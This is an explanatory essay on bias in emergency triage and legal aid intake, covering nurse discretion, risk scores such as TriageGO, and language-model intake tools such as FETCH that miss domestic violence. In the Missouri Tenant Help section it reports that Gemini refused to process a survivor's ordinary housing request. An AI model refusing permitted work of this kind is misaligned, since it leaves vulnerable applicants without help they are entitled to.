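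| Low blood pressure | 0.99 (0.70–1.41) | 0.99 (0.76–1.29) | 1.21 (1.04–1.40) |
| Altered mental state | 1.06 (0.44–2.54) | 1.07 (0.46–2.51) | 1.23 (0.82–1.84) |

Racial gaps appear for pain and breathlessness but not for the other complaints. Patients who arrived with a stroke alert or a heart attack that had already been identified all went to the high-acuity area, whatever their race.

Lower odds could mean that Black and Hispanic patients were less ill. To check, the researchers took about 52,000 patients who ended their visit in the high-acuity area and identified those who had started elsewhere. The odds of having been moved there later were 1.47 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and 1.27 times as high for Hispanic patients. Nurses had apparently more often underestimated how ill Black and Hispanic patients were on arrival.

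The evidence for a contrast between kinds of complaint is weaker. Most of the intervals for measured complaints are wide enough to include gaps as large as those for pain. The strongest evidence is for Black patients with fever. Comparing their result with the one for chest pain gives a p-value of about 0.02, but this is the most favourable of several possible comparisons. Across all complaints, the odds ratio for Black patients was 0.76, at least as far from 1 as the ratio for any single complaint. The complaints in the table cover only about a third of visits, so either the gap extends to many other complaints, or Black patients more often came with less urgent ones.

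The equal treatment of stroke alerts and heart attacks is also weaker evidence of fairness than it seems, because patients enter those groups only after someone has recognised the emergency. A woman whose heart attack the nurse mistook for indigestion is counted as a patient with stomach pain. The protocol guarantees equal treatment once an emergency is recognised, but bias can still affect whose emergencies are recognised.

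The gender figures are more precise and broadly fit the premise, since men's advantage was large for pain and absent for fever. But men also had an advantage for low blood pressure, even though this is a measurement. Chest pain may also be more likely to mean a heart attack in men than in women. Among chest pain patients who ended up in the high-acuity area, women were no more likely than men to have started elsewhere, which suggests that some of the difference at triage reflected need.

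A larger study of children had similar results. In *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients*, Coggan, Bischops and colleagues examined 339,400 visits to a Boston children's hospital. The odds of getting ESI level 2 were 0.70 times as high for Black children as for similar White children. The researchers found no disparity at level 1, the most urgent. Disparities were particularly wide among children with normal vital signs, for whom the nurse has to rely on what the family says and how the child looks.

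### When nurses overrule the handbook

Romero Milà and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to apply the ESI handbook's rules to about 1.4 million emergency encounters, then compared the results with the levels that nurses chose. The gaps between groups were concentrated among patients whom the rules rated as lower risk but nurses could move up. The odds that a nurse did so were 27% lower for Hispanic patients than for matched White patients.

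For example, if nurses move up 30% of the White patients in this group, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.73 gives odds of 0.31 for Hispanic patients, a probability of about 24%. About six of every 100 Hispanic patients would therefore not be moved up when similar White patients would be.

This is good evidence that discretion contributes to the gap, because the handbook's rules already accounted for the patient's recorded signs. A simple remedy would be to stop nurses from moving anyone up, but whether that would help depends on why they do it.

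Suppose the rules rate 1,000 White and 1,000 Hispanic patients as lower risk, but 100 in each group are urgently ill. Nurses move up 300 White patients, including 75 of the urgent ones, and 240 Hispanic patients, including 60 of the urgent ones. If the hospital bans upward moves, it treats both groups the same but misses all 200 urgent patients. This is levelling down, because 135 patients lose timely care and no Hispanic patient is better off.

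The ban would also free the 405 places that went to patients who did not need them. Giving those places to sicker patients from either group would offset some of the loss. A hospital can only weigh the gain against the loss by checking what happened to the patients whom nurses moved up. If few of them were seriously ill, most of the moves were favours and the hospital can end them. If many were, the nurses were noticing something that isn't in the handbook, and the hospital should have them look for it in every patient.

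### Where discretion survives a rule

Rules operate on what staff type in. If a woman says she is short of breath and the nurse writes "anxiety", the nurse has used discretion before the algorithm starts, and the algorithm will rate the woman as lower risk even though it follows the handbook exactly. Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay*, describe the chief complaint in hospital records as the nurse's initial assessment of why the patient came. When they compared admissions and lengths of stay, they also adjusted for the final diagnosis, partly because some patients are less able to communicate their condition. Comparing the triage levels nurses assign with those the handbook prescribes can't detect bias in how the complaint was recorded, so it may understate the effect of discretion.

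Staff also regain discretion when a rule fails to separate cases. ALiEM's *Mistriaging of Pediatric Mental Health Conditions with ESI* reports that 83.5% of visits were assigned level 2 in a study by Hoffmann and colleagues of children with mental health or behavioural symptoms. If a dozen children in a waiting room have the same level, staff need another way to decide who goes first. They might use order of arrival, but they might also be influenced by how effectively each parent complains.

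Written rules can be inaccurate too. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for studies of triage tools with real primary care patients and found four, all of tools that follow fixed rules or decision trees. In a study of 877 people, one Finnish symptom checker agreed with a nurse on urgency in only 53.7% of cases, rating 29% as more urgent and 17.2% as less urgent. Researchers who reviewed 21 critical assessments nevertheless found no patient whose safety had suffered.

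None of the four studies checked whether accuracy differed by race, sex, age, income or any similar characteristic, even where the researchers had collected that data. Three of them treated a nurse's or doctor's triage decision as the correct answer. A tool that shared the clinicians' biases would have looked more accurate in those studies than one that corrected them.

Legal aid offices already decide much of their intake by written priorities, so removing staff discretion would change less there. A computer that applied the same priorities perfectly would refuse the same people. If those priorities serve one group better than another, the office would have to change them to make its service more equal.

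### One risk score in use

A score trained on records can combine more information than a handbook does, and it can rank patients within a level. Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed one such score, TriageGO, for emergency departments, and it has run in several hospitals. As Teeple, Smith and colleagues describe in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, the software takes the patient's age, sex, vital signs, chief complaint, medical history and mode of arrival, but not race. Three models then estimate the patient's chances of being admitted to hospital, of needing an emergency procedure within 12 hours of leaving the emergency department, and of dying in hospital or going straight to intensive care. Thresholds convert these probabilities into a recommended level from 1 to 5. For example, a 15% risk of death or intensive care is enough for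 level 1.

Trained scores generally rank patients better than ordinary triage does. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed four studies of models that predicted which adults would become critically ill. The models had an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.86 and 0.89, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 for ordinary triage. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill had a higher score than one who did not, so scoring patients at random would give 0.5.

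A higher AUC doesn't guarantee a narrower gap between groups. AUC measures how well a model ranks all patients together, so it can rise even if the model ranks one group's sick patients too low. Hospitals also have to pick a cut-off. In the reviewers' projections, AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 visits and wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more patients. Whether either change narrows the gap depends on which groups those patients come from.

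*Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025) compared triage before and after an AI tool was introduced, using data from hospitals in the Yale system. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, sensitivity for high-severity cases (the share of truly high-severity patients whom triage marks as urgent) rose by 7.7 percentage points among Black patients and 2.4 points among White patients. If those figures are right, the gap in sensitivity shifted by 5.3 points in Black patients' favour without sensitivity falling for White patients.

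AI CERTs is a weak source for numbers this important. A hospital should use the paper itself to find each group's sensitivity before and after, and the share of patients without a serious illness who were marked urgent. That share matters because sensitivity rises in every group if nurses just mark more people as urgent, and it can rise most in the group where it started lowest.

A larger problem is that the study compares two periods without a control group, which led Ashour and colleagues to rate it at serious risk of bias. Triage could have improved for other reasons, such as new staff, retraining or a change in which patients came. A hospital that installs a tool to reduce inequity has probably also told its nurses to watch for inequity. Hospitals could separate the tool's effect from these others by introducing it at different sites in random order.

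The developers have a commercial interest in the result. Three of the seven authors, including Hinson and Levin, list an affiliation with Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, which markets TriageGO, and two of the three led the data analysis. The paper had no research grant. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health* (2025), an advertisement for a webinar with the researchers, previews further findings, including a 33% reduction in the time to initial care, but gives no breakdown by race.

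This deployment also does not test what happens when a hospital removes discretion. Nurses reviewed the tool's recommendation and chose the final level, so any improvement came from the nurse and the software together. The results are encouraging because they are the only ones from a multisite deployment that measured equity, but another hospital should treat them as a reason to run its own trial.

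### Cost in place of illness

The algorithm that used cost as a proxy for illness shows how much harm a poor proxy can do. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, obtained its scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients of a large teaching hospital. The hospital used the scores to choose patients for a programme that gave people with complex illnesses extra nurses and appointments.

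The makers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Insurance records have no column for need, so they trained the model to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. This seemed sensible, since sick people do cost more. But cost depends on two things:

expected cost = amount of illness × spending per unit of illness.

Medical costs for Black patients averaged about $1,800 a year less than for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Likely reasons include difficulty getting care, less trust in doctors, and doctors offering them less treatment.

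The model learned this pattern accurately. Suppose the health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic illness on White patients and $1,600 on Black patients. A White patient with four illnesses would have an expected cost of $8,000, and a Black patient would need five illnesses to reach the same figure. The real data showed a similar gap, with Black patients averaging 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8 at the score for automatic enrolment in the programme.

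Two common safeguards would have missed the problem. Removing race from the inputs could not have fixed it, because the model did not use race. An audit comparing predicted with actual costs would have shown the model to be about equally accurate for both groups, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs.

The researchers trained new models on the same records to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when a model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when a model predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

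The number of diagnosed illnesses is also a proxy, and it undercounts illness in people who rarely see a doctor. The remaining error probably still disadvantages Black patients, so the better model may not have removed enough of the bias.

TriageGO's outcomes are closer to medical need than cost is, but one of them, hospital admission, is a doctor's decision. In the Boston children's data, Black children at ESI level 2 had 0.86 times the odds of admission of similar White children at the same level. In Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues' study of adults, Black patients had 0.74 times the odds of admission of White patients after adjustment for triage level, recorded illnesses and vital signs. Some of these differences may reflect need that the records don't capture. But to the extent that Black patients are admitted less often than equally sick White patients, a model that predicts admission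 will learn to rate sick Black patients as less urgent. Death and emergency surgery depend less on doctors' discretion, but they are rare, so a model needs far more records to learn to predict them.

In a law office, the equivalent of cost might be the fee or settlement that a case brought in. An injury firm that trains a score on past settlements can rank a badly hurt cleaner below a slightly hurt executive, because lost earnings are part of the claim. That is the intended result for a firm that depends on settlements for its income, but a legal aid office using the same software would be ranking clients by something it doesn't care about.

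### Accurate predictions that lengthen waits

A score can widen a gap even when it accurately predicts the right outcome. The scheduling model that made Black patients wait longer predicted who would miss an appointment. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani et al., 2022) explains how these predictions lead to longer waits.

Clinics lose time when patients miss appointments, so they book two people into some slots. They lose the least time by double-booking the patients who are most likely to be absent. If two patients share a slot and each has a 40% chance of missing it, both turn up 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and one has to wait. Patients with good attendance records get their own slots and avoid this wait.

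Black patients had a higher predicted risk of missing appointments, partly because the model's inputs reflect how hard it is to get time off or a lift to the clinic. They were therefore given overbooked slots more often, and those who came on time had to wait because the clinic was compensating for other people's absences. Someone who has waited an hour may be less willing to come back, and missing the next appointment would raise their predicted risk again.

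Leaving race out of the model does little here either, because the other inputs carry much the same information. Samorani and colleagues instead changed the scheduling objective to minimise the wait of whichever racial group would wait longest, as well as the total cost of waiting, idle time and overtime. This removed the disparity with little loss of efficiency. But the clinic has to use race to draw up the schedule, which raises legal questions. A clinic could avoid these by using the prediction to offer reminders or transport to patients likely to miss their appointments.

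Legal aid offices lose contact with many applicants and might well buy a similar model. If staff used its predictions to double-book the callers who seemed most likely to lose touch, people with unstable housing and prepaid phones would get the worst service. Staff could instead use the same predictions to decide whom to call twice.

### Illnesses that nobody recorded

Risk scores are trained on incomplete records. *Potential source of bias in AI models* (2025), a paper on blood tests in intensive care, cites a review of 107 risk-prediction tools built on health records, of which 49 took no account of missing data. Developers often assume that a test the doctor did not order would have been normal, which hurts patients whose doctors order fewer tests. Suppose 20% of patients in each of two groups have an abnormal result, and doctors test 80% of one group and 50% of the other, more or less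 at random. The records will show abnormal results for 16% of the first group and 10% of the second, and a model trained on them will rate the second group as healthier.

Teeple and colleagues tested how much missing medical history matters for TriageGO, using 61,782 visits to Johns Hopkins Hospital. The software gets a zero both when a patient does not have a condition and when the patient has it but nobody has recorded it. The researchers therefore ran the model twice for each patient, once with the list of medical problems as it stood at triage and once with the fuller list at the end of the visit.

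The fuller list modestly improved the model's ranking of patients, raising the AUC by 0.03 to 0.06. This gain was about the same for Black and White patients, and other measures improved slightly more for White patients, so the gaps in the triage-time lists did not worsen the model's performance more for Black patients.

This is reassuring for one hospital, but the test could only restore conditions that someone recorded during the visit. At triage, about 36% of both groups had an empty list. At discharge, 24.1% of Black patients and 20.4% of White patients still had one. If doctors investigated Black patients less thoroughly, or wrote down less of what they found, the missing conditions were absent from both runs. Some of the added conditions may also have developed after triage, so the fuller list may have given the model information that no one could have had at triage. To reduce this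 problem, the researchers repeated the analysis without adding sepsis and kidney injury.

A law office has a more basic gap in its records, because it knows how a case ended only if it took the case. A model trained on those records to predict success learns nothing about the people staff turned away. If staff have long refused disability claims from people who speak little English, the model will have almost no such claims to train on, and its score for the next one will be little better than a guess. Following up a random sample of refused applicants would fill some of the gap.

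### Models trained on past triage

The most direct way to automate triage is to train a model on the triage levels that nurses assigned, but the model then learns the nurses' mistakes along with their skill.

Many researchers use MIMIC-IV-ED, a free database of visits to one Boston emergency department, to develop such tools. Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues analysed 389,835 of these visits. They adjusted for the complaint, pain score, vital signs, mode and time of arrival, and recent visits. The odds of getting level 1 or 2 were 0.76 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, 0.79 times for Hispanic patients, and 0.89 times for Asian patients. Men had 1.16 times the odds of women. The researchers warn that models trained on the data may reproduce these differences.

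Models do reproduce biases in staff judgement, at least for sex. In *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) further trained four language models on real emergency records, then changed only the references to the patient's sex in triage notes. The models rated the female version as less severe. The difference was larger when the patient reported more pain and smaller when the nurse had more experience.

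The link between this difference and the nurse's experience suggests that the difference isn't sound medicine, because a patient's illness doesn't depend on which nurse assesses it. Part of the difference could still be justified, since sex can be a legitimate clue to some illnesses. The researchers used the models to study how nurses decide, and a hospital could usefully study its own staff by training a model on its triage records, though that model would be a poor guide to urgency.

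Ordinary accuracy tests cannot expose this kind of bias. If developers check the model against more of the same nurses' decisions, copying an undertriaged patient's level counts as a correct answer. Using past triage levels as inputs causes a similar problem. Coggan, Bischops and colleagues trained a model to predict children's admissions, with the ESI level as one of its inputs. The level carried more weight in predictions for Black children than for White children. If a nurse had rated a Black child too low, the model could therefore underestimate her chance of admission too.

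Nurses make triage errors in both directions, which gives a well-trained score some room to help. Brooks (2024) reports in *Triage* that, in the Californian data of Sax and colleagues, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage than White patients and a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage. Nurses were less accurate about Black patients overall and more inclined to underrate them. A model trained on patients' later outcomes instead of nurses' judgements could reduce both kinds of error.

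### What should decide the choice

A hospital should first find out where its gap arises. It can apply the ESI handbook's rules to last year's visits and compare the results with the levels its nurses assigned. If the gap appears mainly when nurses depart from the rules, the hospital should require a reason for each departure and check how those patients fared. If the gap is present in the rules' results, tighter rules will not remove it, and the hospital should look at how staff record complaints.

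Fixed rules work well when a quick, cheap measurement settles the matter and a false alarm does little harm. An example is giving an ECG to every adult with chest pain, provided that staff define chest pain broadly enough to include women who describe pressure or nausea. Similarly, a legal office that gives same-day attention to anyone with an eviction hearing within a week can identify these people by asking for the hearing date, without using a model.

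A trained score is more useful when many weak signs must be combined and the records contain a trustworthy outcome. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department* describes an agency-funded project that plans to favour models with the best performance and the least biased inputs. Those criteria are reasonable, but the outcome the model predicts deserves at least as much scrutiny as its inputs. The cost algorithm had no race variable and predicted costs well. A buyer should ask the vendor which outcome the score predicts, who decides whether that outcome happens, and whether equally sick people in each group are equally likely to have it.

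If more than one method remains plausible, the hospital can test each on the same past cases, with the same number of patients marked as urgent each time. It should use later events such as emergency surgery, intensive care or death to identify who was seriously ill, then compare the share of those patients that each method catches in each group. For example, staff might catch 84% in one group and 72% in the other, rules 73% in both, and a score 86% and 80%. The rules have the smallest gap, but the score is the better choice because it catches the largest share in both groups.

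That comparison needs a lot of data. Estimating a catch rate of about 85% to within five percentage points takes roughly 200 seriously ill patients in each group. A large emergency department may see that many in months, but a small clinic could take years to reach that number. Most legal aid offices have no comparable outcome data for the people they refuse. These offices are better off with a few written rules than with a score, because when the rules turn away the wrong person, staff can find the rule responsible and change it.

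## Choosing which questions the system asks

A rule that gives same-day attention to anyone with an eviction hearing within a week works only if someone asks for the hearing date. Applicants often don't know which facts matter, so a system that waits for them to volunteer the right ones will work best for people who already know what a nurse or lawyer needs to hear.

In *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, Steenhuis and Harvey (2026) describe a woman who told a newly qualified lawyer that a voodoo doll was harming her. An interviewer who asked nothing further would have sent her away, but the lawyer kept asking questions, learned that a housemate was threatening the woman with violence, and helped her get a restraining order.

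### Fixed lists, generated questions and a mix

The Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, California, uses a fixed list of intake questions. Staff ask about immigration status, household size, income, postcode and type of problem, then about details such as when the eviction notice arrived. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Legal Aid Intake & Screening AI* (2025) reports that such scripts can run to more than seven pages and that an interview may take 20 to 30 minutes. An office can check a fixed list before anyone uses it, and no applicant misses a question because of how she describes her problem. But the list is long because it has to cover every kind of case, and staff must rewrite it whenever the office's priorities change.

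A language model can instead write questions in response to what the person has said. *That's So FETCH* (Steenhuis, 2025) gives the example of someone who types only that they are getting kicked out. The system asks three questions to find out whether this is an eviction or some other dispute. No one has to write these questions in advance, but there is no guarantee that the model will ask about a fact the person's account doesn't hint at.

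Stanford students designed a system for San Bernardino that uses simple rules for citizenship and income, where every applicant needs the same questions, and a language model to interpret the tenant's story and ask follow-ups. The society's staff worried that blunt questions would upset people in distress, so the system explains the reason for the income question before asking it.

### Missouri Tenant Help

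Missouri Tenant Help, the hybrid system that Steenhuis and Westermann piloted, uses written rules to check citizenship, income and location, and a language model to compare the tenant's own account with the local programme's criteria. If a fact is missing, the model generates a follow-up question. For example, a tenant who writes that she got kicked out of her house may have to say whether the landlord gave formal notice or went to court.

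A programme's criteria can change from week to week as grants start and end, and they differ between offices. For example, one programme took disputes over security deposits, and two others gave priority to discrimination cases. Because the model reads the criteria as staff wrote them, updating the system means replacing text instead of reprogramming a decision tree.

In the 2024 tests, the best of the eight models, GPT-4-turbo, gave the expected first response in 39 of 48 cases, and the weakest did so in 27. GPT-4-turbo had an advantage because the two researchers had used it to refine their instructions. GPT-4-turbo asked a follow-up question in nine cases, only four of which needed one.

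In longer conversations, the model had the opposite problem and left out useful questions. Steenhuis and Westermann played tenants who revealed their stories a little at a time, and a managing attorney at Legal Services of Eastern Missouri reviewed the 11 transcripts. The attorney judged the result correct in eight but found that in seven the model had failed to ask a useful question. For example, it did not treat flimsy doors or locks as potentially serious. Steenhuis and Westermann suspect that the attorney wanted enough detail to make a final decision, whereas they had designed the tool only to check whether someone met the minimum criteria. An office has to decide which of these jobs the system is meant to do before it can judge the questions.

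At least one fault of these older models seems to be gone. Google's Gemini refused to process a story from a domestic violence survivor whose landlord would not renew her lease. In 2025, Steenhuis ran newer models on real requests, some describing stalking and abuse, and saw no refusals of this kind.

By April 2025, the tool had been live for about six weeks, according to Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Can LLMs help streamline legal aid intake?* (2025). It was optional and cost about five cents per use. The City of St. Louis's *Request Assistance from the Housing Eviction Law Program (HELP-STL)* lists the website among the help available to tenants facing eviction.

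Other offices have followed. Mid-Missouri Legal Services began testing a text-based system with a few community partners. Paladin, which makes software for pro bono legal work, reported from a 2026 conference that applicants can correct this system's interpretation of their problem. *Expanding Access to Justice with Online Tools* (Glover, 2025) describes AI intake projects in Boston, Virginia, Missouri and Oregon, where the options include a form followed by generated questions. LSC has given Legal Services of Eastern Missouri $78,200 to plan an AI system that covers several ways of applying. Many offices are much less advanced. For *Innovating for Access*, Behnke (2026) interviewed legal aid staff, vendors and experts in autumn 2025 and found that some organisations had no idea where to begin.

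### Two hundred stories with a missing fact

The most informative test of generated questions concerns FETCH, a classifier that matches people with the right kind of lawyer. It sorts a person's description of their problem into 244 categories by combining the answers of several inexpensive language models with keyword matching and an older classifier. If the combined answer is too uncertain, the models propose follow-up questions, and the person sees up to three. The Oregon State Bar, which gets about 100,000 inquiries a year, uses FETCH for online referrals, and the Virginia Legal Aid Society uses it for telephone intake.

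In FETCH's original test, Steenhuis ran it on 419 real requests to the Oregon bar and compared its two best guesses with the category that staff had chosen. It scored 97.4%, with half credit for getting only the broad area of law right. He found no pattern in the few errors and thought that such a low error rate reduced the concern about bias. But the test measured only how well FETCH sorted what people had written. If someone left out the decisive fact, staff might have missed it too when they chose the category.

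Steenhuis and Harvey therefore tested stories with a fact missing. They split sample problems from the Oregon bar into an opening statement and a hidden fact. A language model helped them write 200 variations in which the hidden fact should change the category, and an attorney checked the results. In one, a person with a painful knee injury seems to need a personal injury lawyer. The hidden fact is that the person was hurt while stocking shelves at a part-time job, which makes it a workers' compensation case.

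FETCH sorted each opening statement and could then ask questions. Another model, GPT-4.1, judged whether the hidden fact would answer any of them. If so, FETCH received the fact and sorted the case again.

FETCH asked a useful question in 138 of the 200 scenarios (69%). The table shows the results for those 138. The first category counts as correct if it suited the opening statement alone.

| First category | After the hidden fact | Scenarios |
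|---|---|---|
| Correct | Changed to the expected new category | 72 |
| Correct | Did not change | 26 |
| Correct | Changed to a wrong category | 4 |
| Wrong | Changed to the expected category | 18 |
| Wrong | Still wrong | 18 |

The follow-up's largest benefit was to the 72 people whom FETCH would have sent to the wrong lawyer if it had accepted a reasonable first guess. Steenhuis and Harvey instead emphasise that the follow-up corrected 18 wrong classifications and made only four correct ones wrong. Their comparison also omits the 26 cases in which FETCH received the fact but did not act on it. They call these cases neutral, but the scenarios were meant to change category, and the researchers count them as failures in their own final accuracy figure of 65%. On that stricter count, FETCH asked a useful question and then reached the expected category in 90 of the 200 scenarios, or 45%.

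These figures are a rough guide to real use. The scenarios were synthetic, and the simulated applicants always answered relevant questions truthfully and in full. Real people sometimes withhold facts from a machine. They may also volunteer an important fact, which the simulated applicants could not do. Stronger models than those tested are now available and may ask better questions.

Results differed greatly between types of case, with 20 scenarios in each.

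| What the hidden fact decided | Useful question asked | Expected category reached |
|---|---|---|
| Drink-driving charge or driving licence | 20 | 18 |
| Tenant or landlord | 19 | 18 |
| Injury at work or elsewhere | 19 | 5 |
| Criminal case or restraining order | 19 | 3 |
| Employee or employer | 18 | 11 |
| Custody or child support | 17 | 17 |
| Debtor or creditor | 11 | 8 |
| Bankruptcy or debt collection | 9 | 8 |
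| Employment dispute or agency hearing | 4 | 0 |
| Ordinary family case or domestic violence | 2 | 2 |

In workplace injury cases, FETCH usually asked the right question but then chose the wrong category. Staff who read the file could still correct the category, because the answer is there. In domestic violence cases, FETCH hardly ever asked the right question, so the file would contain nothing to alert staff.

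### Why the missing question hurts women more

In one scenario, a person wants advice on separating from a partner after many disagreements, but does not at first mention that the partner has cut off their access to their bank account. FETCH put all 20 opening statements like this in the expected category, so it would have scored 100% on an ordinary accuracy test.

FETCH asks questions when it is uncertain, and a story about separation is easy to classify as family law. That can't be the whole explanation, because FETCH also classified every custody and drink-driving story as expected and still asked the useful question in 37 of those 40. The models may ask about violence only when the applicant hints at it. When Steenhuis gave FETCH a request for help with a baby that mentioned "a domestic situation", it did ask whether anyone was in danger. A person who is too frightened to hint at violence,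 or who doesn't think of her partner's behaviour as abuse, would not get that question.

FETCH did not use the applicant's gender, and a man who told the same story would have got the same questions. The omission still affects the sexes differently, because a missing question harms only people who had something to reveal:

share of a group missed = share with the hidden fact × (1 − share of those whose fact the system brings out).

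*Detecting Intimate Partner Violence in Family and Divorce Mediation* (Ballard, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues, 2011) cites a study of people in divorce mediation by Newmark, Harrell and Salem, in which 68% of women and 55% of men reported physical violence by the other party. If 100 women and 100 men like them used a system that uncovered one case in ten, as FETCH did, it would miss about 61 women and 50 men. If a better question uncovered nine cases in ten, the system would miss about seven women and six men. Asking everyone that question would nearly eliminate the gap between women and men in missed cases, without the system knowing anyone's gender and without making anyone worse off.

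On those figures, women are a modest majority, 55%, of the people missed. The disparity could be much larger for two reasons. First, if 70% of an office's family law applicants were women, women would be about 74% of those missed. Second, a single shove counts the same as repeated beatings in these figures. If women suffer more of the serious violence, they also suffer more of the harm when a system overlooks it.

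A test that changed only the applicant's name or gender would miss this problem, because FETCH treats both versions of the story alike. To find it, an office has to list the facts that matter most and check how often the system elicits each one.

### Required screening questions

Steenhuis and Harvey suggest adding set questions for certain kinds of case, since experts recommend asking about violence in all family law intake. A rule would detect family law cases and always ask the screening questions, however the model assessed the story. The model could still write the other questions.

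Research with human interviewers supports this. Ballard and colleagues describe a study of couples in marital therapy by O'Leary, Vivian and Malone. Only 6% of wives mentioned violence when asked to write down their main marital problems. When an interviewer asked each wife privately whether there was physical abuse or violence, 44% said yes. On a questionnaire that listed specific acts, 53% reported at least one. The same women answered each time, so some may have become more willing to talk as the study went on, but the increase from 6% to 44% is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

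Ballard and colleagues then ran their own trial at two mediation clinics in Indiana. The mediators had training on partner violence, searched court records and asked about the history of conflict. In a random half of 61 cases, the parents also filled in a questionnaire about specific acts, which the mediators did not see. Parents in 20 of these cases reported physical violence, and the mediators had missed it in 11 of them. Most of the mediators were law students, so experienced staff might have done better.

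A larger trial with professional staff had a similar result. Rossi, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues (2015), in *Detection of Intimate Partner Violence and Recommendation for Joint Family Mediation*, randomly assigned 741 people at a Washington, DC, court programme to one of two interviews. One used broad questions, such as whether there had been violence in the relationship, and the other had 37 specific items, such as whether the partner had hit, kicked or slapped them. People given the specific interview had higher odds of reporting violence, injury and fear. This may partly be because the list included acts that some people would not call violence, which is also a reason to ask about specific acts.

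The specific interview identified more high-risk cases, and when staff used it, they kept a larger percentage of high-risk cases out of joint mediation, where both parties negotiate in the same room. Overall, however, staff were no more likely to advise against joint mediation after one interview than after the other. An intake system that asks about violence therefore also needs a rule for what staff do with the answer.

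Davis's *Intimate Partner Violence Screening Guide* advises professionals to screen every adult with a parenting role, regardless of gender. Screening only women would save time but miss men like those who reported violence in Newmark and colleagues' study.

A weaker alternative is to react when the caller raises a topic. *Meet L.E.S.L.Y., the Pro Bono Center's Innovative AI Concierge* (Conrad, 2026) describes an AI telephone agent that the D.C. Bar Pro Bono Center is introducing this autumn. Staff can choose topics that trigger an immediate transfer to a person. This helps a caller who mentions abuse, but not one who would mention it only if asked.

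Steenhuis and Harvey also considered using an automated filter to catch threatening messages. They did not add one because a filter for violent language might screen out people reporting violence they had suffered.

### Distress and length

Asking about violence can bring back a traumatic experience. There is limited evidence on how often this does lasting harm, though Steenhuis and Harvey cite research suggesting that such questions have only a slight negative effect on people in research interviews. Someone filling in a form alone at night may be more vulnerable than someone talking to a researcher. Offices can reduce the risk by explaining why they ask, as Davis recommends, and by letting people skip a question or speak to a staff member. FETCH shows a telephone number on every screen.

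Ballard and colleagues warn that people may not answer accurately when the person they fear is present. A human interviewer can arrange a private call, but a web form cannot detect who is looking at the screen. The form could ask whether it is safe to answer now and offer a call at another time.

Asking more questions also makes the interview longer. The Oregon State Bar's *Lawyer Referral Service* offers a match in three to four minutes, which it could not do if every family case required a 37-item interview. People who gave up partway would get no help, and some patients who tried the Limbic chatbot found even its questions overwhelming.

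A short screen may capture most of the benefit. In the marital therapy study, one direct question produced 44 of the full list's 53 percentage points. The developers of the 37-item interview have also produced a shorter version. *Comprehensive Guidance for Using the MASIC-S* (Applegate, 2024) explains that the developers used item response theory, a statistical method for working out how much information each question contributes. An online system could ask everyone with a family problem two or three questions, and a trained person could then conduct the full interview with those who answer yes. At least one question should cover control of money or movement, because a person whose partner has blocked her bank account could truthfully say that nobody has hit her.

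An office can't require questions about everything, so the best ones to require are about facts that would change what staff do, that people tend not to volunteer, and that lead to serious harm if missed. A hearing date meets these criteria as well as violence does, but FETCH asked a useful question about agency hearings in only four of 20 scenarios.

### Plain language

People can't usefully answer a question they don't understand. Seven Oregon State Bar employees who tried an early version of FETCH complained about jargon such as "EEOC", the abbreviation for the federal agency that handles job discrimination. They also disliked questions that repeated each other or asked for something the person had already said. Such repetition may reasonably lead an applicant to conclude that nobody is listening.

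Steenhuis and Harvey first tried to fix this by changing the models' instructions. The first revision asked for simpler words, and the second added examples and substitutions, such as "court order to stay away" for "restraining order". An AI judge passed 83% of the original sets of questions, 84% from the first revision and 90% from the second. An experienced attorney compared the two revisions on 146 requests. She preferred the first 79 times and the second 64 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and most of the time she liked neither. The AI judge was apparently rewarding compliance with the written rules, so an automated score isn't reliable evidence that an office's questions are clear.

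Bar staff were much happier after the researchers replaced one of the cheap models with GPT-5, at an estimated extra cost of $300 a year. That is strong value if the improvement is real, but the evidence is conversations with staff, not a measured comparison. Staff and attorneys also know what the legal terms mean, while the people most likely to struggle with a question are applicants with little education or limited English, and the researchers had removed requests in other languages from their data. Before launch, an office could ask a few such applicants to explain each required question in their own words.

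Plain wording also affects what people reveal. Someone asked "Has there been abuse?" must put a legal or moral label on her own relationship, but she only has to report what happened if she is asked "Has your partner ever hit or kicked you?"

### Taking a medical history

Doctors leave out questions too. Ballard and colleagues cite a study by Hamberger, Saunders and Hovey in which 22.7% of women at a family medicine clinic reported partner violence in the past year, but doctors had asked only 1.7% about physical abuse at their latest visit. A system that always asked could do much better, provided someone was available to respond.

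A hospital should measure how completely a conversational system takes a history separately from how well it sorts patients once it has a complete history. The chatbots that recognised nearly every condition from a full description did much worse when volunteers had to describe the problem themselves. To measure completeness, triage nurses could list the facts they need for each common complaint, such as when chest pain began and whether it spreads to the arm or jaw. The hospital would then withhold some of these facts in test cases, as Steenhuis and Harvey did, and count how many the system elicits.

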